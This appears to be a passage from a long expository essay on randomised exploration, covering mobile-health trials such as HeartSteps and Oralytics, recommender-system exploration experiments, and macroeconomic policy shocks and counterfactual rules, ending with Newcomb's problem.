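| Suggestion | Extra steps, average over the trial | Extra steps at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Either kind | 35 (14%, p = 0.06) | 167 (66%, p < 0.01) |
| Walking | 59 (24%, p = 0.02) | 271 (107%, p < 0.01) |
| Standing or stretching | No detectable effect | |

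A designer needs to know how the effect of a suggestion changes over time, which the average does not show. If the effect fell in a straight line from 167 steps and averaged 35, it would have reached zero in the fourth week. A separate study, *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, found that sending any message initially added 729 steps a day, but this effect also shrank over time.

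People may have tired of the suggestions, or the app may have stopped being new. The random draws give some evidence on this because they also changed how many suggestions each person had recently received, but only slightly. With 35 decisions a week and a 60% chance of a suggestion at each, a person who was always available would get 21 a week on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The trial is therefore informative about the effect of one more suggestion on somebody who already gets three a day, but much less informative about an app that sends three a week.

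Yu and Qian used the minute-by-minute data to find out when people responded. The extra steps began about 10 minutes after a notification and tapered off around 40 minutes, so the half-hour outcome missed part of the response. People also responded more on weekdays and when they had recently been sedentary, and a rule can use these differences to decide when to send notifications.

### Probabilities that follow the evidence

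The first trial kept its probabilities fixed, so it sent as many suggestions in the sixth week as in the first. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the design of a second version that learns separately about each user and updates its estimates every night. The team built it for people with mildly raised blood pressure to use for 90 days, and prepared it with data from the first trial.

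- **State.** Steps in the previous half hour predicted steps in the next one, but not how much a suggestion would add. The team therefore used them to predict ordinary walking and left them out of the model of the suggestion's effect.
- **Starting beliefs.** If a feature had a statistically significant influence in the first trial, its estimate became the starting value. Otherwise the app started from zero and with half the usual uncertainty, so that only strong evidence from the user would make the feature matter.
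- **Simulation.** The team simulated the 37 earlier participants to choose settings such as how far ahead the app should look.

The app also keeps a running measure of dose. At each decision it multiplies the previous dose by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent anything since the last decision. Half of a suggestion's contribution is gone after about 14 decisions, or just under three days. From the dose x, the app estimates η(x), the future activity it would lose by sending another suggestion now. It then uses a version of Thompson's scheme to set the probability of sending to

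P(immediate effect > η(x)), but never below 0.1 or above 0.8.

For example, suppose the app estimates the immediate effect of a suggestion at 0.3 log steps, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If it ignored later effects, the probability of sending the suggestion would be 84%, which the upper limit would reduce to 80%. If sending it would reduce later steps by 0.2 on the same scale, the probability falls to 63%.

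The limits serve a different purpose from η. They make the app try both options even when one seems clearly better, so that it can detect changes in the user's response and later analysts don't face very large weights. However, the user loses some benefit when the app tries the worse option. If a walking suggestion added 59 steps every time, withholding it on a fifth of occasions would lose about 59 steps a day.

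The app also uses the propensities in its own learning. Its regression multiplies the effect of a suggestion by A − p, where A is 1 if the app sent a suggestion and 0 otherwise, and p is the propensity. Given the state, A − p averages zero, so a mistake in the model of ordinary walking adds noise to the estimated effect but does not bias it, as with Athey and Wager's scores.

In simulations, the new method earned more total reward than standard Thompson sampling for 29 of the 37 participants. However, the simulated people responded to dose in the way the algorithm assumed, which gave it an advantage. In a pilot with eight real users, the average number of steps in the half hour after a decision rose by 125 compared with a first week without suggestions. This before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of the season and of everything else in the app.

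For one of the eight users, the estimated effect of suggestions fell below zero, but the app kept sending them with a probability of 0.2 to 0.4. Another user responded strongly until about 10 July, but the app did not begin to cut back until 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the algorithm needed to respond faster to signs of burden.

### Rationing messages at random

The second and third versions of HeartSteps also sent messages to interrupt long periods of sitting. The team wanted an average of 1.5 of these a day, spread evenly over the moments when a user was sedentary. If the app used up its allowance early in the day, it would learn little about situations that usually arise later.

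The HeartSteps app aims to send an average of 0.5 messages per four-hour block, spread evenly over the user's sedentary moments. If every block contained 20 such moments, the app could send a message at each with probability 0.025, but it has to set each probability before the number of later moments is known. In *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*, Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) examined how well it did this for 82 people. They conclude that it met both aims on average, but not for every person.

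The app sent 10,137 messages at 166,742 eligible moments, an average probability of about 6%. A typical message would therefore get a weight of about 16 in an inverse-propensity estimate. The app averaged only 1.1 messages a day over the 9,423 days with data, though it had little chance to reach 1.5 on days with few eligible moments.

The evaluation is harder because the database stored only whether a user was available for a message, not why they were unavailable. The app could not send a message if the user had been very active, had a disconnected tracker, had asked not to be disturbed or had received a notification in the past hour. The last reason depends on the app's own earlier decisions, so an analyst can't tell whether an unavailable hour resulted from the user's behaviour or the algorithm's.

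### Learning from 140 decisions about toothbrushing

Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. In a trial from September 2023 to July 2024, it decided twice a day, for 70 days per person, whether to send each of 79 people a prompt. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* how they designed Oralytics to learn from only 140 decisions per person.

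The main design choice was to pool everyone's data in one model. The app updated the model each Sunday and used it to set each person's probability of a prompt from the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and use of the app. A separate model for each person could in principle fit that person better, but the data were very noisy, and the toothbrush recorded no brushing on 48% of occasions. In simulations based on the trial, pooling gave an average of 69.7 seconds of brushing per session and separate models gave 69.4, so the choice made little practical difference.

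The designers also planned for software failures. Every morning the app prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days. If the server failed, the phone followed the last schedule it had received, and if the server could not use a person's data, it drew each prompt with probability 0.5. The server went down twice for two days, affecting 23 people the first time and 24 the second. Decisions made during a failure are still usable if the log records which schedule the phone followed and its propensities. The team lost the data of seven people to a storage error.

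Over the trial, the app's algorithm calculated with steadily increasing confidence that a morning prompt helped people who had brushed poorly, had received prompts on 45% of recent occasions and had not opened the app the day before. To check whether this could be luck, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times with the effect of a prompt in that state set to zero. Confidence often rose just as much in the simulations, so the apparent learning was probably noise.

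Two other states passed the test. Prompts helped in the evening for people who had brushed poorly and received few prompts, but did not help in the morning for people who already brushed well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. Trella and colleagues examined 16 states, so about one could pass by chance at the usual 5% level. The test also depends on how realistic the simulated people are.

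*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes that this was a one-arm trial, so everyone had the app. The random prompts can be used to estimate the effect of a prompt, but not the effect of the app as a whole, because there was no comparison group without it. Trella and colleagues planned a randomised controlled trial as the second phase.

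In *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) draw on HeartSteps, Oralytics and a third app to recommend that such systems log each decision, the state of the system at the time and any errors. Developers can then feed a stored state back into the software and check that it produces the same output. This is harder for apps that run entirely on a phone or watch, which may not have room for a full log.

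### From one trial to the next

Data from one trial may not fit the next group of users. Gazi and colleagues point out that people's needs and technology can change within a few years, and that a user who gets too many badly timed messages may delete the app. Developers therefore want to test an algorithm on simulated people first.

Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, built such a simulator for HeartSteps. Participants in the second and third trials, in Seattle, walked most around midday, while those in the fourth, in Southern California after the pandemic began, walked most in the morning and late afternoon. The simulator first learns ordinary walking patterns from about 1,500 people in a national health study who wore trackers but received no suggestions. It then learns how people respond to suggestions from earlier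 HeartSteps trials.

Using data from the second and third trials, the simulator reproduced walking patterns in the fourth better than simpler methods did. A simulator that matches how people walk can still mispredict how a different schedule of suggestions would change their walking. Xu and colleagues leave testing its use in choosing an algorithm to future work.

The learning problem is even harder in ADAPT, a nine-month trial of 75 people scheduled to start in autumn 2026. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's app, which is meant to improve how people feel about being active. A survey measures this once a week, but the app makes 12 decisions a week for each person, so its algorithm has to estimate which decisions contributed to a single score.

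To learn from so little data, the app relies on experts' assumptions about cause and effect. A suggestion may make people feel better about exercise within days, but it may also make the app seem less useful and so reduce later benefits. The app uses daily measurements along both paths, such as step counts and page views, to estimate how much each decision contributed to the weekly score. If the experts have left out an important path, the app may credit the wrong decisions.

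ADAPT will send suggestions with probability 0.5 in the first week, then keep every probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The app uses randomised value functions, the method that worked in the diver example. It keeps a set of these functions, and the probability of sending a suggestion is the share of them that give sending a higher value than not sending, within those limits. This makes the propensity easy to calculate and log.

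### Why ordinary tests undervalue exploration in recommenders

A health app decides whether to send a message, but a video platform chooses among billions of items. If the platform recommends only videos it expects people to like, a new video may never get enough viewers to establish that it is good. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, using a Google short-video platform with billions of users.

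Platforms usually test a change with an A/B test, which gives it to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. When the change is exploration, these tests often show no effect on engagement or a negative one. Suppose the treatment group sees some little-known videos and enjoys most of them less than its usual recommendations. One turns out to be excellent, and the platform begins to recommend it to everyone, including the control group. Both groups benefit from the discovery, but only the treatment group was shown the worse videos, so the comparison mainly reflects those. Random assignment of users can't fix this, because one group's treatment changes what the other group sees.

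Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. Each arm might get 5% of users and 5% of videos. All of a creator's videos went into the same arm, and users saw only videos from their own arm. The two shares have to match because if 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each video would get about a twentieth of the attention it would get from a full launch, and the experiment would show almost no change.

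In the treatment arm, the platform reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had enough positive interactions, it no longer qualified for these places and had to compete normally. The researchers then compared how many videos in each arm succeeded without reserved places.

| Positive interactions needed | Time allowed | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
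| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration thus found future hits as well as videos with small audiences. The short-term gap between the arms also widened over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators in the treatment arm making more successful videos. But viewers' time is limited, and new videos may succeed at the expense of others, so these counts don't show that viewers were better off.

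In a second experiment, on viewers, the platform hid a random share of its videos from each person in one group for four weeks. Different people lost different videos, so none disappeared from the platform. A model of survey answers was used to predict how many of each day's users were satisfied with the platform. That number fell roughly in proportion to the loss of discoverable videos, and the decline grew over time.

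Su and colleagues combine the two results to argue that exploration benefits viewers in the long run, because it increases the number of videos that can find an audience. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hiding videos at random also removes people's established favourites, so the loss may be larger than the gain from adding the same number of new successes. Su and colleagues also warn that the benefit may level off as the catalogue grows. In addition, the first experiment gave both arms a much smaller catalogue, which the second experiment suggests is worse for users.

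They also tested an algorithm that ranks videos by random draws from its estimates of how likely the user is to finish them, as in Thompson's scheme. They ran an ordinary A/B test for six weeks with 0.3% of traffic in each arm. Positive interactions with recent videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on how new the videos were, and people engaged with 1.25% more topics. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, so exploration need not be a short-term loss. These figures exclude any benefit from a better catalogue, because it would have reached both arms.

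In *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Le and colleagues (2021) also argue that exploration can improve people's experience fairly soon. They single out serendipity, when people enjoy something unexpected, as improving their experience in the longer term.

### Random titles far down the page

Logging propensities is awkward when an algorithm ranks hundreds of videos by random draws, because the platform would usually have to repeat the draws many times to find the probability that a particular video came first. Picking videos uniformly from a fixed pool makes the probabilities easy to calculate, but most of the videos will suit the viewer poorly.

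Chen and Hegde (2025), in *Where to Explore*, tried to reduce that drawback by choosing where the random titles appear on a television streaming platform with over 100 million monthly users. They looked for a position on the homepage that about 10% of sessions reached but that supplied only about 1% of engagement. They used that position for a row called "Something Completely Different", filled at random from a pool of titles that had passed a basic quality check.

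As an alternative, they inserted random titles into the main "Recommended for You" row. If that row supplies 20% of engagement, putting random titles in 5% of its positions puts about 1% of engagement at risk, as with the separate row. Compared with a homepage without random titles, the separate row changed engagement by +0.28% (p = 0.062), and inserting titles into the main row changed it by −0.13% (p = 0.431). Neither change was statistically significant. The results suggest that exploration did little harm to engagement in either case, but they don't establish that the separate row was better.

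The team then used the random row to find pairs of titles. If people who had watched title A often watched title B when it appeared at random, the platform began to suggest B to other viewers of A. Adding these suggestions to the homepage raised engagement by 0.94% (p < 0.001). The control group got no extra source of suggestions, though, so the test can't separate the value of random data from the value of an extra source. A better comparison would give the control group the same kind of suggestions, built from ordinary viewing data.

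The data also cover only people who scroll far down the page. Chen and Hegde put the row there because they regard scrolling as a sign that someone is ready for something new. But the results may not apply to people who choose from the first row if those people respond differently. Randomising the titles removes the platform's influence over which title appears, but it doesn't show how people who never see the row would respond.

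### How much randomness to allow

Designers have to decide how small the probability of choosing an action can be. Suppose they want to compare two actions whose results are equally variable, as precisely as they could with 1,000 decisions made by fair coin toss.

| Probability of the less favoured action | Its weight | Decisions needed | Times the app takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,000 | 500 |
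| 0.2 | 5 | 1,563 | 313 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2,778 | 278 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 5,263 | 263 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 25,253 | 253 |

Reducing the probability of choosing the less favoured action from 0.5 to 0.2 avoids 187 uses of that action. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.01 avoids only another 60 and takes 16 times as many decisions to learn the same amount. Very small probabilities therefore mostly spread a similar number of uses over a longer time. This suits a platform with millions of users a day, but it suits a health app poorly because there are few decisions per person and the effect of a message may fade within weeks.

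This helps explain the fairly high minimums in HeartSteps and ADAPT, but they also guarantee some unwanted messages. With a minimum of 0.1 and five decisions a day, a HeartSteps user who is always available will get about 45 suggestions in 90 days, even if the app has conclusive evidence that they do no good. A maximum limits the burden on users and leaves some occasions without a message for comparison. The HeartSteps maximum of 0.8 still allows an average of four suggestions a day, so a separate limit on the daily total may protect users better.

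The probability of sending a message should sometimes be zero, as with a walking suggestion while someone is driving. HeartSteps and ADAPT also let users turn messages off for a while. Results then apply only to moments when users were willing to receive messages, but a rule that respects their choice needs results only for those moments.

An ethics board reviewed the plans for the health trials before anyone took part. Trella and colleagues obtained approval for their protocol and consent procedures and registered the trial publicly. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* reports ethical approval and informed consent for a year-long HeartSteps trial. For consent to mean much, participants need to know that the app will sometimes choose an action other than the one it estimates to be best.

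Chen and Hegde's safeguards concern engagement instead. If an A/B test shows that the random row significantly reduces engagement, they move or remove the row. This protects the platform and its average user, but a small average change can hide a larger loss for a few people. For example, an occasional user may stop using the platform after one bad evening.

Who benefits from the random choices also matters. The second version of HeartSteps learned about each person separately, so a badly timed suggestion could improve that person's later ones. Oralytics pooled its data, so people who joined early took part in experiments that mostly helped those who joined later. On a video platform, a viewer who watches a poor new video mainly helps other viewers. A platform can limit the burden on each person by capping the number of random items they see, and with millions of users it would still collect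 plenty of data.

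## Policy shocks in economies where people anticipate the rule

A health app can randomise whether it sends a message, but central banks raise interest rates when they expect inflation. Comparing years of high and low rates therefore mixes the effect of the rate with the effect of the conditions that led the bank to set it. To separate the two, economists look for policy shocks, which are departures of a policy instrument from the prevailing rule. In 2004 Christina and David Romer estimated such shocks for the United States by removing the part of the central bank's rate changes that its own forecasts could explain. In 2015 Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi identified them using financial market movements in the minutes around the bank's announcements.

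If these departures are unrelated to everything else that affects the economy, an analyst can use them like the random part of the restaurant's prices. But a diner cares mostly about tonight's price, while a firm deciding whether to build a factory cares about interest rates for years to come. So the firm's response to a surprise depends on what it expects the central bank to do next.

### Why a surprise can mispredict a rule

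Suppose raising this year's interest rate by one percentage point lowers this year's inflation by 0.5 points, and an expected one-point increase in next year's rate lowers this year's inflation by another 0.5. A surprise one-point increase for this year only lowers this year's inflation by 0.5 points. A new rule that keeps the rate one point higher in both years lowers it by 1. An analyst with perfect data on one-year surprises would predict only half the effect of the new rule.

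Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data can change when policy changes, because people adjust their decisions to the policy they expect. This argument is known as the Lucas critique, and its standard example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be lower when inflation is higher. If a government keeps inflation high to reduce unemployment, people may come to expect the inflation, and unemployment may return to its earlier level.

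Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts two views. Glenn Rudebusch found in 2005 that the critique had modest importance for models of monetary policy, but Jesper Lindé had argued in 2001 that the usual test can't detect the problem in small samples. If Lindé is right, failing to detect it is weak evidence that it is absent. The survey also describes a 2020 argument by Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro that the estimated Phillips curve became flatter because the policy rule changed. If a central bank offsets most rises in demand before they affect inflation, little relationship between demand and inflation appears in the data, even if the underlying relationship is as strong as ever.

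### Building a new rule out of shocks to the old one

Economists usually predict the effects of a new rule with a structural model, as Todd and Wolpin did for school subsidies. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that in many economies the responses to policy shocks are enough to predict these effects. Their method needs both current shocks, which move the interest rate away from the rule now, and news shocks, which are announcements that the rate will depart from the rule later.

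Suppose that in the two-year economy above, a rise in costs would push inflation up by 2.2 points this year and 1.2 next year if interest rates did not respond. The old rule raises the interest rate by one point for each point of inflation, and the central bank wants to know what would happen if it raised the rate by two points instead. An analyst who has seen only the old rule can find out as follows.

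1. Estimate how the interest rate and inflation respond to the rise in costs under the old rule.
2. Estimate how they respond to a current shock and to a news shock.
3. Find the sizes of the two shocks, both revealed at the start, that would make the rate twice as large as inflation in both years.
4. Add up the responses.

Here the answer is a current shock of 0.8 points and a news shock of 0.6.

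| | Rate, this year | Rate, next year | Inflation, this year | Inflation, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in costs under the old rule | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Current shock of 0.8 | +0.53 | 0 | −0.27 | 0 |
| News shock of 0.6 | −0.13 | +0.40 | −0.13 | −0.20 |
| Total | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The current shock raises the rate by only 0.53 because it also lowers inflation, which lowers the rate under the old rule. The totals are exactly what the new rule would produce. This year's inflation, for instance, is 2.2 − 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8. The method works because people in this economy base their decisions on the expected path of the interest rate and not on the reason for it, so shocks that produce the same expected path as the new rule lead to the same decisions.

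In 1995 Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed a simpler method, which uses a new surprise each year to make the rate follow the new rule. In the example, it gives a rate of 1.8 and inflation of 0.9 this year, instead of 1.6 and 0.8. This year's inflation responds too little because people still expect the old rule next year.

For a longer horizon, let x₀ and z₀ be the estimated paths of the outcomes and the policy instrument after the rise in costs, under the old rule. Let the matrices Θ_x and Θ_z contain their responses to a policy shock at every horizon. If the new rule requires B_x × x + B_z × z = 0, the analyst solves

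B_x × (x₀ + Θ_x ν) + B_z × (z₀ + Θ_z ν) = 0

for the list of shocks ν. The analyst doesn't need to know how households and firms make decisions, or even what the old rule was.

The result rests on two main assumptions. Responses must be linear, so that a shock twice as large has twice the effect and the effects of different shocks add up. Policy must also influence people only through the current and expected path of the instrument. McKay and Wolf show that many standard models of the business cycle satisfy both. But the method is poorly suited to a change in the inflation target, which alters the economy's long-run position. It also fails if people use the central bank's decisions to work out something the bank knows and they don't, because the rule then affects what they can learn from each decision. And if the new rule is compatible with several different outcomes, the method finds only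 one of them.

### Two shocks instead of twenty

An analyst needs 20 distinct shocks to reproduce any path of quarterly interest rates over five years. When fewer are available, McKay and Wolf use least squares to find the combination that comes closest to satisfying the new rule, and they report the remaining gap. If the analyst in the example had evidence only on current shocks, the new rule could hold this year, but next year's rate would be 0.8 instead of the 1.6 required under the rule.

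McKay and Wolf tested this with the two American series of monetary shocks, asking how different rules would have changed the economy's response to a contractionary shock to investment technology. The Romers' shocks move interest rates fairly briefly, while Gertler and Karadi's produce a more gradual change.

| New rule | How well the two shocks reproduce it |
|---|---|
| Keep output at its normal level | Well, from about two quarters after the shock |
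| Respond strongly to inflation and output | Well, except around two quarters after the shock |
| Keep total spending (nominal GDP) on target | Very accurately |
| Hold the interest rate constant | Poorly, because the rate still falls too much |

They also looked for the policy that would best stabilise output and average inflation, and found that it differed little from what the central bank had done. This is limited evidence that the bank's policy was good, because the search covered only combinations of two interest-rate paths. The investment shock is also fairly short-lived, which made the new rules easier to reproduce. A longer-lasting shock would require evidence about announcements of rates far into the future, and such evidence is scarce. The method also assumes that the two series have different effects because they capture different policies, not because of estimation error.

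In the lecture slides *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, Wolf suggests using a structural model only to fill in the responses to shocks that nobody has observed. Wolf also extends the result from single disturbances to average business cycles and historical episodes, for example to ask what would have happened if interest rates had risen earlier after the pandemic.

Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, examines that episode with a sequence of surprises. Moving the first rate increase from February 2022 to November 2021 lowers inflation but causes a deeper and longer fall in output. Wang argues that such exercises are most credible for short periods and moderate changes, because a long run of large surprises in the same direction would lead people to suspect the rule had changed.

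*Control VAR* (2025) identifies another difficulty, which is that a surprise may predict later policy that would have happened anyway. Suppose that after a surprise increase of one point, next year's rate is 0.8 points higher on average, but the surprise causes only 0.5 points of that. An analyst who attributes the economy's whole response to this year's increase then wrongly includes the effect of the other 0.3 points. McKay and Wolf's method matches whole paths of the instrument, so it can still use such a surprise, but only if the later change is also unrelated to the state of the economy.

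Even with enough shocks, the estimated responses are uncertain. Most studies treat them as exact when choosing a policy, which is certainty equivalence again. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) compares this practice with a Bayesian rule that averages over the uncertainty. In simulations based on American data, the Bayesian rule did better for at least 95% of the parameter values drawn. The median regret from certainty equivalence was almost eight times that of the Bayesian rule when the central bank acted through repeated surprises, and three times when it announced a path.

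They then considered the choice facing the Federal Reserve at the start of 2006, using only data available at the time. With three identified shocks, the Bayesian rule recommended announcing a moderate rise in interest rates followed by cuts. Under certainty equivalence, the recommended path changed shape and even sign depending on whether the bank acted through surprises or an announcement. The surprises that either rule required were also large for several quarters in a row, so it is hard to believe people would keep being surprised.

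### When people half expect a change

Hennessy and Strebulaev (2020), in *Beyond Random Assignment*, argue that even random policy changes can produce wrong estimates of a policy's causal effect. In their model, a firm gradually builds up capital while the government changes policy for reasons unrelated to the economy. If the policy is a tax on profits, the true causal effect is the difference between the firm's investment under a permanently low tax and under a permanently high one. The analyst instead measures how much investment jumps when the tax changes.

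If the tax alternates between two rates, the 2015 version of the paper by Hennessy and Strebulaev implies that

measured response / true effect = R / (R + λ₁ + λ₂).

Here R is the discount rate plus depreciation minus the growth of profits, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the yearly rates at which the government switches from one tax to the other. If each tax lasts ten years on average, both λs are 0.1. If R is also 0.1, the measured response is a third of the true effect. Firms respond weakly to a tax cut because they had already invested in anticipation of the cut and expect the government to reverse it.

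With more than two possible tax rates, the measured response can have the wrong sign. Suppose firms expect one permanent tax cut, equally likely to be any size from 0 to 10 points, after an average wait of five years. With R at 0.05, they already invest as if they had a permanent cut of 4 points. If the actual cut is 3 points, they reduce investment, so an analyst would conclude that tax cuts discourage investment. If the cut is 8 points, investment rises by half the true effect. The sign is wrong for any cut smaller than 4 points, which has a 40% chance of occurring.

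The measured response equals the true effect if the policy variable is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value always equals its current value. Firms then invest as if the current tax would last forever, both before and after each change. Exploration noise around a fixed rule does not meet this condition, because people expect the next draw to bring the instrument back towards the rule. Hennessy and Strebulaev list independent shocks among those that make the measured response smaller than the true effect. A government that randomly raised or lowered a tax each year might therefore find almost no effect on investment and wrongly conclude that a permanent change would do little.

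Those calculations assume that firms know how the government chooses its policies. *Learning, parameter drift, and the credibility revolution* (Hennessy and Livdan, 2021) models firms that learn this from each policy change they see. The same tax cut can then raise investment at one time and lower it at another, for example if it leads firms to expect less generous cuts in future. Two analysts who study identical random cuts in different decades could get conflicting answers even if neither makes a statistical error.

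### Evidence that changes because someone will use it

The government in these examples does not learn from its own experiments. Chemla and Hennessy (2020), in *Rational expectations and the paradox of policy-relevant natural experiments*, show what can happen when people expect it to. According to the Lucas critique, responses measured under one policy rule may change under another. Chemla and Hennessy argue that even before the rule changes, the measured responses depend on how people expect the government to use them.

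In an example from the 2016 version by Chemla and Hennessy, a government temporarily relaxes a limit on pollution in two industries. Each industry's benefit from polluting is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the other's, and firms know only their own industry's benefit. The government will estimate both benefits from the increase in investment. It will relax the limit permanently only if their average is below 0.6, because larger benefits would lead to too much polluting investment.

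Suppose a firm's industry has a benefit of 1. The average will be below 0.6 only if the other industry's benefit is below 0.2, so the firm sees a 20% chance that the change will last. It raises investment by 1.0, but would have raised it by 1.67 if it had known the change was permanent. An analyst who assumes that firms expect the change to last would estimate the benefit at 0.6 instead of 1.

An analyst who knows the government's criterion and the firms' prior beliefs can correct this error, but not always. The experiment in the example lasts nearly seven years on average. If it lasted only about two, the same formula implies that industries with benefits of 0.53 and 1.0 would increase investment by the same amount, so the analyst could not use the size of the response to tell them apart. The first industry gains less from polluting but has a 67% chance of keeping the relaxed limit.

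A randomised control group helps, because treated and untreated firms in the same industry have the same expectations about what will follow the experiment. These expectations cancel out of the comparison if the cost of changing investment is quadratic, firms face no fixed costs, and they can sell capital for what they paid. Otherwise some bias remains. In one example with a control group, the analyst estimates a benefit of 0.70 when the true benefit is 1.

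Chemla and Hennessy call this a paradox, because the evidence is free of this bias only if the government can't or won't use it. The bias depends on people making long-term commitments. It can arise without firms trying to influence the result, which each firm in the model is too small to do. Someone deciding whether to respond to a walking suggestion has little reason to care how the app will behave next year, so the problem should be much smaller in health apps than in business investment.

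### What separates the two sides

Both sides agree that people respond to the whole path of policy they expect. They disagree mainly about how well an analyst can measure that path. In the tax example, firms had invested as if they would get a 4-point cut, so a 3-point cut amounted to an unexpected 1-point increase. An analyst who recorded it that way would find that investment fell after a tax increase, as theory predicts. Hennessy and Strebulaev's own correction does much the same by comparing the change in investment with the change in the expected value of capital instead of with the change in the tax.

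McKay and Wolf's method also depends on measuring policy relative to what people expected. This is easier for interest rates, because bond prices show how expectations change when a central bank makes an announcement. No comparable market exists for most taxes or pollution limits, so the analyst usually has to assume what firms expected. The objection is therefore more serious for rare changes in taxes and regulation than for moderate changes in interest rates.

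Good data on expectations would not solve every problem. McKay and Wolf use the average path of interest rates after past shocks, but in Hennessy and Livdan's model people revise their beliefs differently after each shock. In Chemla and Hennessy's model, firms care only about the expected path, as McKay and Wolf require, but each industry expects a different path for reasons related to the effect the analyst wants to measure. Fixed costs of investment would also violate linearity, because a small change might produce no response and a slightly larger one a big jump.

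"Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule" describes a further limit, which it attributes to John Cochrane. A policy rule works partly because of what the central bank would do in situations that the rule prevents. If the threat of that response succeeds, those situations never occur and the data contain no evidence of the response, a problem that resembles a failure of overlap.

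### Central banks that experiment on purpose

A central bank could create its own policy shocks, but they would have to be large or continue for a long time. Suppose the interest rate affects inflation only in the same quarter, and all other influences move inflation with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the bank adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.25 points to the rate each quarter, it needs 64 years to estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.25. With a standard deviation of one point it needs four years, but borrowers and lenders would face large, arbitrary changes in interest rates every quarter.

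Independent quarterly draws would also show only the effects of changes that people expect to disappear by the next quarter. To measure the effects of announcements, the bank would have to choose whole policy paths at random, announce them and keep to them.

Most research on central-bank experiments considers a less crude approach, in which the bank adjusts its policy slightly to make the results more informative. Wieland studied this in *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning* (1999; published version 2000), using the uncertainty that followed German reunification. A bank that estimated the effects of its policy but ignored the value of better estimates could keep money growth and inflation too high for a long time. Taking that value into account stabilised the economy significantly better.

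Like Feldbaum's dual controller, an uncertain central bank also has a reason to be cautious. Wieland finds in *Monetary policy and uncertainty about the natural unemployment rate* that caution usually outweighs the motive to experiment, except when uncertainty is very high and inflation is close to its target. Yetman (2002) likewise finds in *Probing Potential Output* that a Canadian central bank should usually experiment only a little to learn how much the economy can produce.

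In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2007) measured how much a central bank gains from experimenting when it is unsure which of two models is true. In one model, each percentage point of inflation lowers unemployment by about 0.28 points, even if people expected it. In the other, only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, by about 0.25 points for each point. The models imply very different policies, but they fitted American data from 1948 to 1963 almost equally well.

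In the 2005 version of their paper, Cogley and colleagues compared a central bank that experiments deliberately with one that updates its beliefs but chooses policy as if they would never change. Experimenting reduced the total loss from unemployment and inflation by less than 1%, even though the calculation assumes a very patient bank.

This finding depends on the bank having little to learn. The bank knows every coefficient in both models, and ordinary shocks eventually reveal which model is true, so an experiment only helps the bank find out sooner. A bank that doesn't know the coefficients may never learn them, as in Kaji and colleagues' inflation example. Cogley and colleagues assumed that the bank knows the coefficients because the calculation would otherwise have been too large to carry out.

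That difficulty is a reason for a real central bank not to experiment, because the calculated gain comes from the best possible experiment, and a badly designed one can be worse than none. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, objected to running experiments on a real economy "solely to sharpen your econometric estimates". Lucas thought grand social experiments were "best admired at a distance", because other people bear the consequences. Svensson and Williams (2008) add that a central bank's learning does not always help the economy, partly because the public in their model learns the same things at the same time.

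### Exploring in a way that others can predict

Decision theorists have a closely related problem. *Predictable Exploration*, an online essay, points out that an agent that occasionally acts at random learns what happens when it acts unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when others can predict the action.

In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the open one, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor knows the agent's usual habit but can't foresee its occasional random choices.

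| Agent's usual habit | Payoff from the closed box alone | Payoff from both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take both | $0 (random exploration) | $1,000 |
| Take the closed box alone | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (random exploration) |

The agent's experiments show that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, whichever choice it usually makes. This is correct for a choice that the predictor can't foresee, but an agent that habitually takes both boxes ends up with $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. A central bank would make the same kind of mistake if it judged a new rule by the effects of its policy surprises, because it would be comparing actions while everyone still expected the old rule.

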